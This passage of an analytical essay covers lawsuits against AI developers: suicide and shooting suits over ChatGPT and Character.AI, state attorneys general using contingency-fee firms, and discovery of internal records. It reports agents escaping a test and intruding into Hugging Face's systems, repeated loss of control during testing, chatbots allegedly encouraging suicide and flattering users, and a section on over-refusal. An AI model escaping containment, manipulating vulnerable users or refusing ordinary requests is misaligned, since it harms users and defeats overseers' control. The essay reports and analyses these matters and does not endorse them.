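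The developers' best argument on this point is probably that users have a right to receive information, even if a chatbot wrote it. But even human speech can lose its protection. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. Four of the November suits similarly allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately encouraging suicide, although it would be hard to show that a company acted deliberately through a chatbot.

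Section 230 looks like a weaker defence here than it was for social media, because it covers information that someone else provided, and ChatGPT writes its own replies. The law firm Houston Harbaugh expects developers to argue that a chatbot works more like a search engine, drawing on existing material. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said it does not cover generative AI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, but no appeals court seems to have settled the question.

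Causation may be the hardest issue for the families. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are liable only in limited circumstances. OpenAI responded to the Raines that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused it. His parents can reply that ChatGPT need not have been the only cause. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, may be able to avoid part of this dispute. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

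When a user attacks someone else, the plaintiffs also have to show that the developer should have foreseen the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is much weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI had already flagged the attacker's account.

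California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The Tumbler Ridge families want a court to apply a similar duty to a company with more than a billion users. Even if a court agrees, they will have to show that a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

A win in the suicide cases might not help the victims of violence much. The estate of Adams's son has its own federal suit, which OpenAI wanted put on hold for the California cases. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his reasoning that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that what it knew about suicide may differ from what it knew about harm to others.

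A developer could also try to move a case to private arbitration under its terms of service. Character.AI did this to a Texas mother, who told a Senate hearing in 2025 that the company had also argued her son's contract limited its liability to $100. However, minors can usually cancel contracts, and California courts generally let relatives bring their own wrongful death claims even if the dead person had agreed to arbitrate. Victims of a shooting never accepted the terms. The clause is therefore most likely to keep adult users who survive out of court, though Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about whether updated terms bind existing users.

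### What changed, and when

| Date | Suits, hearings and laws | Company changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI adds a suicide-hotline pop-up and a notice after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much |
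| May 2025 | Conway lets most of the Garcia case proceed | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, and Adam's father testifies to the Senate | OpenAI announces age estimation and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a chatbot safety law | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
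| November 2025 | Seven more families and users sue OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle with families | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and announces GPT-4o's withdrawal |
| February 2026 | A judge coordinates twelve suits against OpenAI | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, and OpenAI promises to refer more accounts to the police |
| March 2026 | A Tumbler Ridge family sues OpenAI in British Columbia | |
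| April 2026 | Tumbler Ridge families sue OpenAI in US federal court | |

The dates alone don't show what caused each change. The companies' explanations help, but they are not neutral. In California, a plaintiff claiming strict product liability can use a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier design was defective, so OpenAI has a reason not to credit a lawsuit for any improvement. Arnold & Porter advise developers that parental controls and age checks can improve safety and help their defence in court.

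The Raine suit best explains the timing of ChatGPT's parental controls. OpenAI promised them on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, writing that it had planned to say more after its next major update but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to do so sooner. A week later it added that the work was already under way. The New York Times published a long article about him on the same day as the suit, so the press deserves some of the credit.

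Pressure from officials probably did more than the Raines' lawsuit to bring about age checks. OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages hours before the Senate hearing. Earlier that month, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring, had warned the company about child safety. The suit still contributed indirectly, because Edelson PC represented the Raines at the hearing.

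Character.AI made the largest change. It first limited minors to two hours a day, and by 25 November 2025 it had stopped them from having open-ended conversations. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It also faced lawsuits: ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted five product liability cases against it and Google that month. But two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the company's announcement, and California had just passed a law that, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, requires a protocol for preventing suicidal content and limits on sexually explicit content for minors. The threat of regulation is at least as good an explanation for the change as the suits.

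OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o mostly followed its own plans. The company first removed the model in August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, and restored it within days because users complained. It announced the final withdrawal one day before the hearing on whether to coordinate the suits, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The timing may be a coincidence, but the suits gave OpenAI another reason to drop a little-used model that could lead to more suits.

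In late February 2026, OpenAI promised to change its rules on contacting the police, after the press reported that its staff had discussed the Tumbler Ridge account and after Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. The Gebala family sued about two weeks later. Political pressure is the simpler explanation for the promise, though OpenAI may well have expected a suit.

Meta's conduct also suggests that injury suits over chatbots were not essential to such changes. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said it was training them to avoid romantic conversations and discussion of self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. The November 2025 tracker listed no product liability suit against Meta over a chatbot. The comparison is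 imperfect because Meta was facing thousands of suits over social media.

The suits therefore seem to have sped up some changes, but none clearly depended on a suit alone. No known judgment or settlement requires any of the changes, so they count as deterrence rather than regulation by litigation. A developer could reverse most of them at any time, except where a law such as California's now requires them.

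### Visible safeguards and deeper incentives

A developer can add safeguards that parents and juries will notice without changing the features that keep people talking to the chatbot. Parental controls, for example, would have done nothing for most of the users in the first group of cases. Of the eight users in the coordination petition, only Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, were minors. The other six were between 23 and 48.

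Even for children, OpenAI's parental controls are easy to avoid. A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. They also depend on parents seeing a danger, and Mathias Habib's father told reporters the family had not been worried about ChatGPT. Mathias died almost seven months after the controls launched and two months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. If that is true, OpenAI's changes did not protect him, though one case is not enough to tell how many other people they protected.

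The petition blames five features for users' dependence: memory for intimate details, humanlike empathy, flattery, encouragement to keep talking, and constant availability. OpenAI has reduced the flattery, but it began in April 2025, before anyone had sued it over a death. ChatGPT is still always available and still remembers its users unless they turn memory off. The commercial incentive to keep people talking evidently remained after the Raine suit. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version that could "act like a friend" for people who wanted one. The New York Times reported that in the same month the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

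Still, some of the changes were substantial. Character.AI stopped offering its main product to minors. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians, a change that affected adults as well as children. In the company's own tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An improvement of that size could matter more than any parental control if it carries over from the tests to real conversations.

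### Whether suits make chatbots too cautious

Fear of lawsuits could also lead developers to make chatbots refuse useful requests. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He did not attribute the restrictions to the Raine suit, but the timing makes it a plausible cause. He also said that OpenAI would soon relax most of the restrictions.

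Refusing to answer can also do harm. Researchers led by a team at RAND, a policy institute, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Gemini often declined to answer even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. Google was already a defendant in the Garcia case when the results came out, but there is no evidence that the suit made Gemini more cautious. In a separate survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. This evidence is weak because it is self-reported, but it suggests that a blanket refusal to discuss suicide could lead to deaths.

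There is little sign so far that lawsuits have deterred developers from offering medical products. OpenAI launched a health service inside ChatGPT the day the Garcia settlement became public. The epilepsy case could deter developers, especially if a jury awards a large sum.

Plaintiff firms can make developers pay for harmful answers but hardly ever for harmful refusals. If a chatbot tells a user to stop taking her blood thinner and she has a stroke, she has a claim. But she would struggle to find a lawyer if the chatbot refused to discuss her medication and she had a stroke because she never learned that stopping was dangerous. The main pressure against excessive caution therefore comes from users who complain or switch to another chatbot.

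## Private law firms that sue AI developers for state governments

State attorneys general can hire private plaintiff firms to do much of the work in a lawsuit, a practice that grew quickly with the tobacco suits of the 1990s. Unlike families who sue a chatbot maker, an attorney general often doesn't have to prove that the chatbot injured or killed someone. At least eleven states have now sued OpenAI, and private firms appear to be working on nine of those suits.

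### How a firm gets a state as its client

The idea for a state's lawsuit often comes from a law firm. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland who now works at a corporate law firm, says in Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) that firms "always shop cases to the AGs". They pitch at conferences for attorneys general, and he says the pitches typically come from the same national plaintiff firms.

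By October 2025, Nachawati Law Group and Wade Kilpela Slade had contracts to sue the Chinese shopping app Temu for Arkansas, Nebraska and Kentucky. That autumn, the Oklahoma Attorney General (2025) invited sealed bids for a similar case. In November, the office hired the same two firms on a contingency fee, probably for that case (Oklahoma Attorney General, *Contract for Legal Services*, 2025). Competitive bidding, which critics of these arrangements want states to use, may not bring in new firms, because a firm that has already written the complaint for three other states can do the work more cheaply.

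Sometimes the state investigates first and then looks for a firm. In one solicitation, the Kansas Attorney General asks the firm to review the evidence, assess the chance of winning, and sue only if the attorney general agrees. A firm working for a contingency fee has an interest in recommending a suit, since it earns nothing by advising against one.

The best public record of a state hiring a firm to pursue an AI developer is the Iowa Attorney General's letter of 29 April 2026, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026). The attorney general's office asked Iowa's Executive Council, a group of senior state officials, for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave on contingency to investigate and possibly sue OpenAI. The office argued that no court had yet decided such claims and that a suit would take much time and labour. It also wrote that a competitive process was "not feasible under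 these unique circumstances", without explaining what made them unique. The letter contains no proposed fee percentage and no evidence that the council agreed.

Firms also bring experience from suing other industries. The plaintiff firm handling Kentucky's suit against Character.AI had a leading role in the opioid and social media cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

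### Powers that private clients lack

Suppose Ruth Keller's lawyers suspect that the developer knew its chatbot gave dangerous advice about blood thinners. They would normally have to file a complaint, and often defeat a motion to dismiss, before they could demand the developer's test results. An attorney general can use an investigative subpoena to demand them before deciding whether to sue.

In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI. Their subpoena covered advertising, health data, children, older users and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them), according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026).

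A second round of demands followed in August, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* orders OpenAI to name everyone involved in that test, and every employee who had raised concerns about the safety of testing any model. A plaintiff firm acting for a private client could hardly have demanded such a list within six weeks of the event. But a company can resist a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, complains that OpenAI answered his with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

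States can also claim civil penalties, which do not depend on anyone's losses. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court found that the company had misled 50,000 Florida parents and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $500 million, even if none of their children had been harmed. Such penalties work like statutory damages, except that a general ban on deception covers almost anything a company tells the public. A state can therefore seek penalties over AI testing even though no legislature has set one specifically for careless testing.

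States also avoid some obstacles that stop private suits. A state does not need a judge to certify a class, and the arbitration clause in a chatbot's terms of service generally does not bind a government that never accepted those terms.

These advantages make a state an attractive client. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of recovering $100 million for a state after four years, for a 20% fee. At a required return of 20% a year, the expected fee is worth $2.9 million today. If the case costs $1.5 million, the same as the hypothetical suit over one death, the firm has an expected gain of about $1.4 million, compared with an expected loss of $0.5 million in that suit.

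### The firms behind the suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, the first state to do so. Keller Postman (2026) announced the same day that it was the state's outside counsel and cited the $1.4 billion privacy settlement it had helped Texas win from Meta. The announcement does not mention a fee.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits share the same counsel and contain long identical passages. Iowa's letter makes Kibler Fowler & Cave the most likely firm, but this is an inference. No contract showing the fee in any of the eight suits seems to be public.

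| Suit | Outside firm | Fee terms | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Keller Postman | Not public | Child safety and deception, with agent incidents added in September |
| Eight states, October 2026 | Shared, but not named in press reports | Not public, though Iowa had proposed a contingency fee | Child safety and deception, with claims about insecure testing |
| Texas, late 2026 | None reported | None reported | Harmful advice and addiction among children |
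| California, November 2026 | None listed on the complaint | None reported | Insecure testing and loss of control over agents |

Outside counsel in the first two rows may well be working for contingency fees, but not every state pays that way. The lists of state suits also contain mistakes. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI in mid-October. It includes one by Pennsylvania, but the complaint it links to concerns Character.AI.

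### Claims about children and misled customers

In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The advice Keller received would fit this claim well, and a state would not have to prove that the advice caused her stroke.

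Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the others. Arizona accuses OpenAI of making false statements about its product's safety and suitability for teenagers, and of hiding its use of flattery and humanlike behaviour to make users dependent. The state also calls the product addictive and inadequately tested, and objects to unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice.

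The other states adapted these claims to their own laws. Arkansas added claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance, and a claim under its children's online privacy law. Montana alleges that OpenAI collected children's data and people's precise locations without consent. Iowa emphasises harm to older residents, for which state law allows larger penalties.

Texas makes similar claims. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state sued under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

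OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers into ChatGPT and works with outside experts. It told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or practical tasks. These figures are evidence against the claim that the typical teenager cannot stop using ChatGPT. But the worst alleged harms involve the few users who talk to it for hours, and an average is little guide to their use.

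The attorneys general could have sued together, as most states did against Meta. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, explained that separate suits let each state use its own consumer law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wants parents from his state on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 bills introduced had not received a committee vote.

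Separate suits also put more pressure on OpenAI. The federal system for combining similar cases does not cover suits that stay in state courts, so the company may have to argue the same points before eight judges, each of whom could order different changes. OpenAI says it wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable position, because a user who finds ChatGPT too restricted can switch to a competitor that no state has sued.

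### Claims about agents that entered outside systems

The Hugging Face intrusion raises a different legal problem because the danger did not come from anything OpenAI was selling. The agents were experimental, and the tests were meant to keep them away from the outside world.

Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August because they thought it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records and asked it to stop certain cybersecurity tests until it could show it could run them safely. The letter could not compel OpenAI to stop the tests, but the attorneys general warned the company that lawsuits might follow.

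On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that the state had asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models while its case continued. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face intrusion and other agent incidents alongside complaints about children's privacy. No court appears to have ruled on the motion. It did not cause OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, which the company had recently announced would last until it had better safeguards.

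The October suits also mention the intrusion. Arizona treats it as deception, alleging that OpenAI failed to secure its tests and hid the resulting incidents from consumers. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the states want penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. On the day the states sued, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents.

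California is the only state whose suit is mainly about these dangers. Attorney General Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while experimenting with its models, yet assured the public that it kept these experiments under strict control. The company allegedly missed warnings in the weeks before the intrusion and learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

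The suit relies on two claims. The first, under California's unfair competition law, accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. This claim depends on what the company said, so a developer that ran equally dangerous tests but had never promised to contain them would be harder to sue for deception.

The second claim, public nuisance, addresses the danger itself. Courts have long accepted that storing explosives in a city can be a nuisance even before anything explodes. If a judge sees insecure testing the same way, California could get an order to make it safer without waiting for a disaster. OpenAI could answer that it has fixed the problem, or that a judge is not qualified to decide how to contain an AI agent. The analogy is also untested, and courts disagreed about extending nuisance law even to opioids.

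These claims partly solve the problem of the near miss at the water utility, a case no plaintiff firm would take because there were no damages. A state could seek penalties if the agent's developer had lied about its safeguards, and could ask for a court order to prevent a repeat. A firm working for the state on contingency could then be paid even though nobody was hurt, provided its contract gave it a share of the penalties.

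It is less clear that contingency-fee firms would choose such cases on their own. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, Keller Postman was already working for Florida, and Iowa had already asked to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave. The claims about agents were added later to suits about consumers and children. The one suit built around loss of control lists only state lawyers, who don't earn a percentage of any recovery. One suit is limited evidence, and the intrusion happened only five months ago, but public officials seem to have done more than private firms to bring this danger into court.

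### What the firms earn and what the public gets

States usually pay law firms a smaller percentage of the recovery than injured people do. Edelson PC typically charges 20% in contracts obtained by Bloomberg Law, including those for Minnesota's and Utah's suits against TikTok. The firm received $1.9 million of the District of Columbia's $9.5 million settlement with Google in 2022.

The fees can still be very large. Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million, or 27% of the $1.38 billion privacy settlement that Texas reached with Google in May 2025. The settlement did not require Google to change its practices.

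Critics worry about this kind of outcome. At a 27% fee, the firm would have lost $27 million for every $100 million that Texas gave up in return for limits on Google's conduct, though the decision was the state's.

Texas's settlement with Meta is also weak evidence that these suits change conduct. Texas sued over Facebook's face recognition in February 2022, three months after Meta announced that it would shut the system down. The suit therefore did not cause the shutdown, though it may make Meta more careful with such data in future.

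States that hire outside counsel sometimes win limits on a company's conduct as well as money. The plaintiff firm Motley Rice represented some of the states that sued Meta over teenagers' mental health, and Meta's consent judgment with the states contains a long list of terms governing the company's conduct. Attorneys general can insist on such terms.

Some states limit what a firm can earn. Under a 2010 Florida law, the attorney general may promise a firm up to 25% of the first $10 million, smaller shares of each further $5 million up to $25 million, and 5% of anything above that. The total fee cannot exceed $50 million. A firm would therefore earn less than a seventh of Norton Rose Fulbright's maximum fee on a recovery the size of the Texas settlement with Google. Once the recovery passed $930 million, the firm would earn nothing extra and might push less hard for more money, which could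 make conduct terms easier to negotiate.

The cap also discourages firms from taking uncertain cases. In the example of a 30% chance of recovering $100 million, Florida's limits cut the fee from $20 million to $8.5 million. The expected fee would be worth about $1.2 million today, less than the $1.5 million cost, so a firm interested only in profit would decline the case. A flat limit on percentages protects taxpayers when a firm wins easily, but it can leave a state without a lawyer for a new and difficult claim about AI.

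### Whether public lawyers stay in charge

Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who has defended technology companies against states, objects most strongly to contingency fees in consumer protection cases. He argues that a state's lawyers should use discretion and act "in the interest of justice". A government lawyer should drop a weak case even if the company would pay to settle it, but a firm working for a contingency fee loses money by doing so.

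The California Supreme Court considered this objection in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010). A group of cities and counties had hired contingency-fee firms to bring a public nuisance suit against lead paint makers, and the paint makers asked the courts to forbid the arrangement. In 1985 the same court had removed a private lawyer whose hourly rate doubled if he succeeded in a city's nuisance case against an adult bookstore. In the lead paint case, it allowed contingency fees as long as the governments' own lawyers actually controlled the litigation.

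The court required the contracts to give public lawyers complete control of the case and a veto over the firms' decisions. A public lawyer with supervisory authority must be personally involved, and only public lawyers may decide whether to settle. Defendants must be free to contact the public lawyers without going through the firms. Florida's 2010 law sets similar conditions.

The lead paint decision may support suits against AI developers less than it first seems to. The judges distinguished that case from the bookstore case partly because lead paint had been illegal for decades, so a loss for the defendants would not close anyone's current business or restrict future speech. An order to stop developing models would interfere with OpenAI's main business, and a chatbot's answers may count as protected speech. In California, a firm seeking that order for a contingency fee might face disqualification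 even under close supervision. The ruling does not bind Florida's courts, and an hourly fee would avoid the problem.

There is little evidence about who really controls the suits against OpenAI. The identical passages in the October complaints suggest that one team drafted much of the text for all eight states, but they don't show who would decide on a settlement. The differences, such as Iowa's count on agents, could mean that each office shaped its own case, but the shared lawyers could also have written them to suit each state's law. Settlement talks would be better evidence, but they are private. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company that Oregon had sued, went to court in 2025 to get records about the state's use of plaintiff firms.

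States see a need for some control. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2593* (2026), introduced at the request of Kobach's office, required local governments to hold an open meeting before hiring a contingency-fee firm and to obtain the attorney general's approval. The version published by the Kansas Secretary of State also requires a report explaining each refusal. These rules apply to cities and counties, so they do not restrict the arrangements Kobach makes for the state.

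Defenders of outside counsel reply that small states could not otherwise sue a large company. Hilgers told Bloomberg Law that Nebraska's consumer team has six or seven lawyers on any given day, while some large states employ hundreds of attorneys. He added that small states use contingency fees to avoid risking taxpayers' money. This is a strong argument for hiring outside help but a weaker one for contingency fees, since eight states could share an hourly bill or join a larger state's suit. Under either option, however, taxpayers would have to pay if the suit failed.

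Small states also have the most difficulty meeting the California court's conditions. Assigning two lawyers to supervise the OpenAI case would take up about a third of Nebraska's consumer team. If the state assigned none, the firm would in practice make most of the decisions, whatever the contract said.

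## What lawsuits bring to light and what they lead companies to conceal

Public and private lawyers can both use a lawsuit to make a developer hand over records it would not otherwise publish. Those records can change how customers, legislators and other plaintiffs treat the company even if the suit fails, so lawsuits can regulate developers through disclosure as well as through their outcomes. The prospect of disclosure also gives a company a reason to be careful about what it studies and writes down.

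### How evidence reaches the public

In discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, attorney-client privilege allows a company to withhold confidential legal advice, but the company normally has to list what it is withholding. A judge can punish the company for hiding or destroying other evidence.

At first, the public sees little of what a lawsuit uncovers. Early in most large cases, the judge signs a protective order, which lets each side mark documents as confidential and forbids the other side to share them. More comes out when lawyers file documents to support a motion, because court files are generally open unless someone persuades the judge to seal them. A trial reveals even more, but most cases settle before trial.

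Suppose Ruth Keller's lawyers had found a message in which an engineer warned colleagues about the chatbot's answers on blood thinners. After the $900,000 settlement, the protective order would probably require the firm to return or destroy the message, and the settlement might forbid Keller to discuss its terms. Other users taking the same drug would not learn of the warning. If the developer paid extra for silence, Keller and her firm would both gain by agreeing.

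Judges could resist such secrecy but often don't. In a 2019 investigation, Reuters found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of 115 large federal product cases.

### What the tobacco and Meta files contained

The tobacco suits produced the best-known public archive. In 1994 a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, whose top lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. Minnesota then demanded the whole industry's files in its suit. The companies claimed privilege over many of them, but privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. Under that exception, the judge ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents.

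Minnesota's 1998 settlement made the tobacco companies open their files to the public, and the national agreement later that year made them put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco now hosts more than 14 million of these documents. They helped the federal government win a 2006 ruling that the companies had deceived the public for decades. Unlike most settlement terms that govern conduct, an archive stays useful however the product changes.

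The Markup's *We're Basically Pushers* (2026) describes a plaintiffs' brief that cites sealed Meta documents. According to the brief, Meta researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%, but the company published only the 3.1%, as an upper bound. Plaintiffs' lawyers chose these figures, and "mild" could cover a lot of harmless habits. Still, a reader of Meta's published study could not have known the 55% figure existed.

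### What has come out about AI developers

Copyright suits seem to have exposed more internal company files so far than any other kind of suit. In September 2026 a court unsealed evidence from the case that the *New York Times* and other news organisations brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) reports that employees of both companies had privately warned that their products could replace journalism. *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (Moren, 2026) quotes Brent Hecht, a Microsoft research director, calling the copying of news for training perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history".

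These suits have also tested how much a developer can keep secret by involving lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's claims that messages about training and pirated books were confidential, because the messages were not legal advice.

Lawsuits have revealed much less about safety testing. A complaint published by Tech Justice Law, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that Sam Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into one week. It also quotes a warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but the researcher Jan Leike had already posted that remark publicly when he left OpenAI in 2024.

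A newer disclosure came from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company he co-founded. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed review by the company's deployment safety board. California's investigation produced OpenAI's alleged admission that it had repeatedly lost control of its agents. Neither disclosure came from a contingency-fee suit for an injured client, though discovery in the ChatGPT injury cases may yet reveal more.

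### Users' conversations as evidence

In lawsuits over chatbots, much of the evidence is what users typed. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. The news organisations suing OpenAI wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) records OpenAI's objection that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the few it had destroyed could hardly matter. OpenAI had to keep new logs until that September.

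The news organisations then asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argues that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with claims that ChatGPT copied articles, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

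Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both OpenAI's proposed search and the privacy objection. The conversations that the search would have left out have some value as evidence, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people ordinarily use ChatGPT for. The news organisations also would have had no good way to check a search that OpenAI ran alone.

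The order still intruded on the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. The conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample left out business and university customers. The sample therefore came from ordinary users, who are probably the most likely to discuss a divorce or an illness. Removing names may not hide the identity of someone who mentions her town, her employer and her diagnosis. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate the company's filter against reproducing protected text.

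OpenAI defended its users' privacy, but it also had an interest in keeping the evidence from its opponents. In July, the news organisations suing it asked for sanctions, alleging that the company had misrepresented its ability to search its own data (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge the claim because the public version of a key deposition was mostly blacked out, according to The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff.

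The Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT are an easier case, since they bear directly on the shooting. On 3 December a federal judge in San Francisco refused to keep them secret. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that they are due to become public on 8 December, except for some identifying details and anything that would help someone make weapons or explosives. The plaintiffs had requested those exceptions. Any suit over a dangerous model will require some secrecy, because the best proof that the model can help build a weapon may be the instructions it gave.

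### Why a company might prefer not to know

A document showing that a company knew of a danger makes it easier to prove negligence and can justify punitive damages. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its chatbot worsens delusions. A $1 million study would settle the question, and fixing the problem would cost $60 million in lost use. If the problem exists and the developer doesn't fix it, the developer expects to pay $40 million in damages, or $120 million if it knew about the problem.

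Without the study, the expected cost is half of $40 million, or $20 million. With it, the developer would fix any problem it found, because fixing it would cost $60 million and leaving it would cost $120 million. Its expected cost would be $1 million plus half of $60 million, or $31 million. A developer interested only in money would skip the study, because finding a problem would lead it to pay for the fix.

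Fear of lawsuits seems to have led Philip Morris to shut down research on nicotine. In the early 1980s its scientist Victor DeNoble showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, and in 1984 the company closed his laboratory. He told Congress in 1994 that the company had feared the results would hurt it in litigation.

The best evidence from social media concerns four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023, after families had begun suing. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes researchers relaying advice from Meta's lawyers to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability that government investigators could use, and to block or redesign mental health research because of the lawsuits. Judge Yvonne Williams applied the crime-fraud exception in October 2025, but she found only probable cause and did not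 decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

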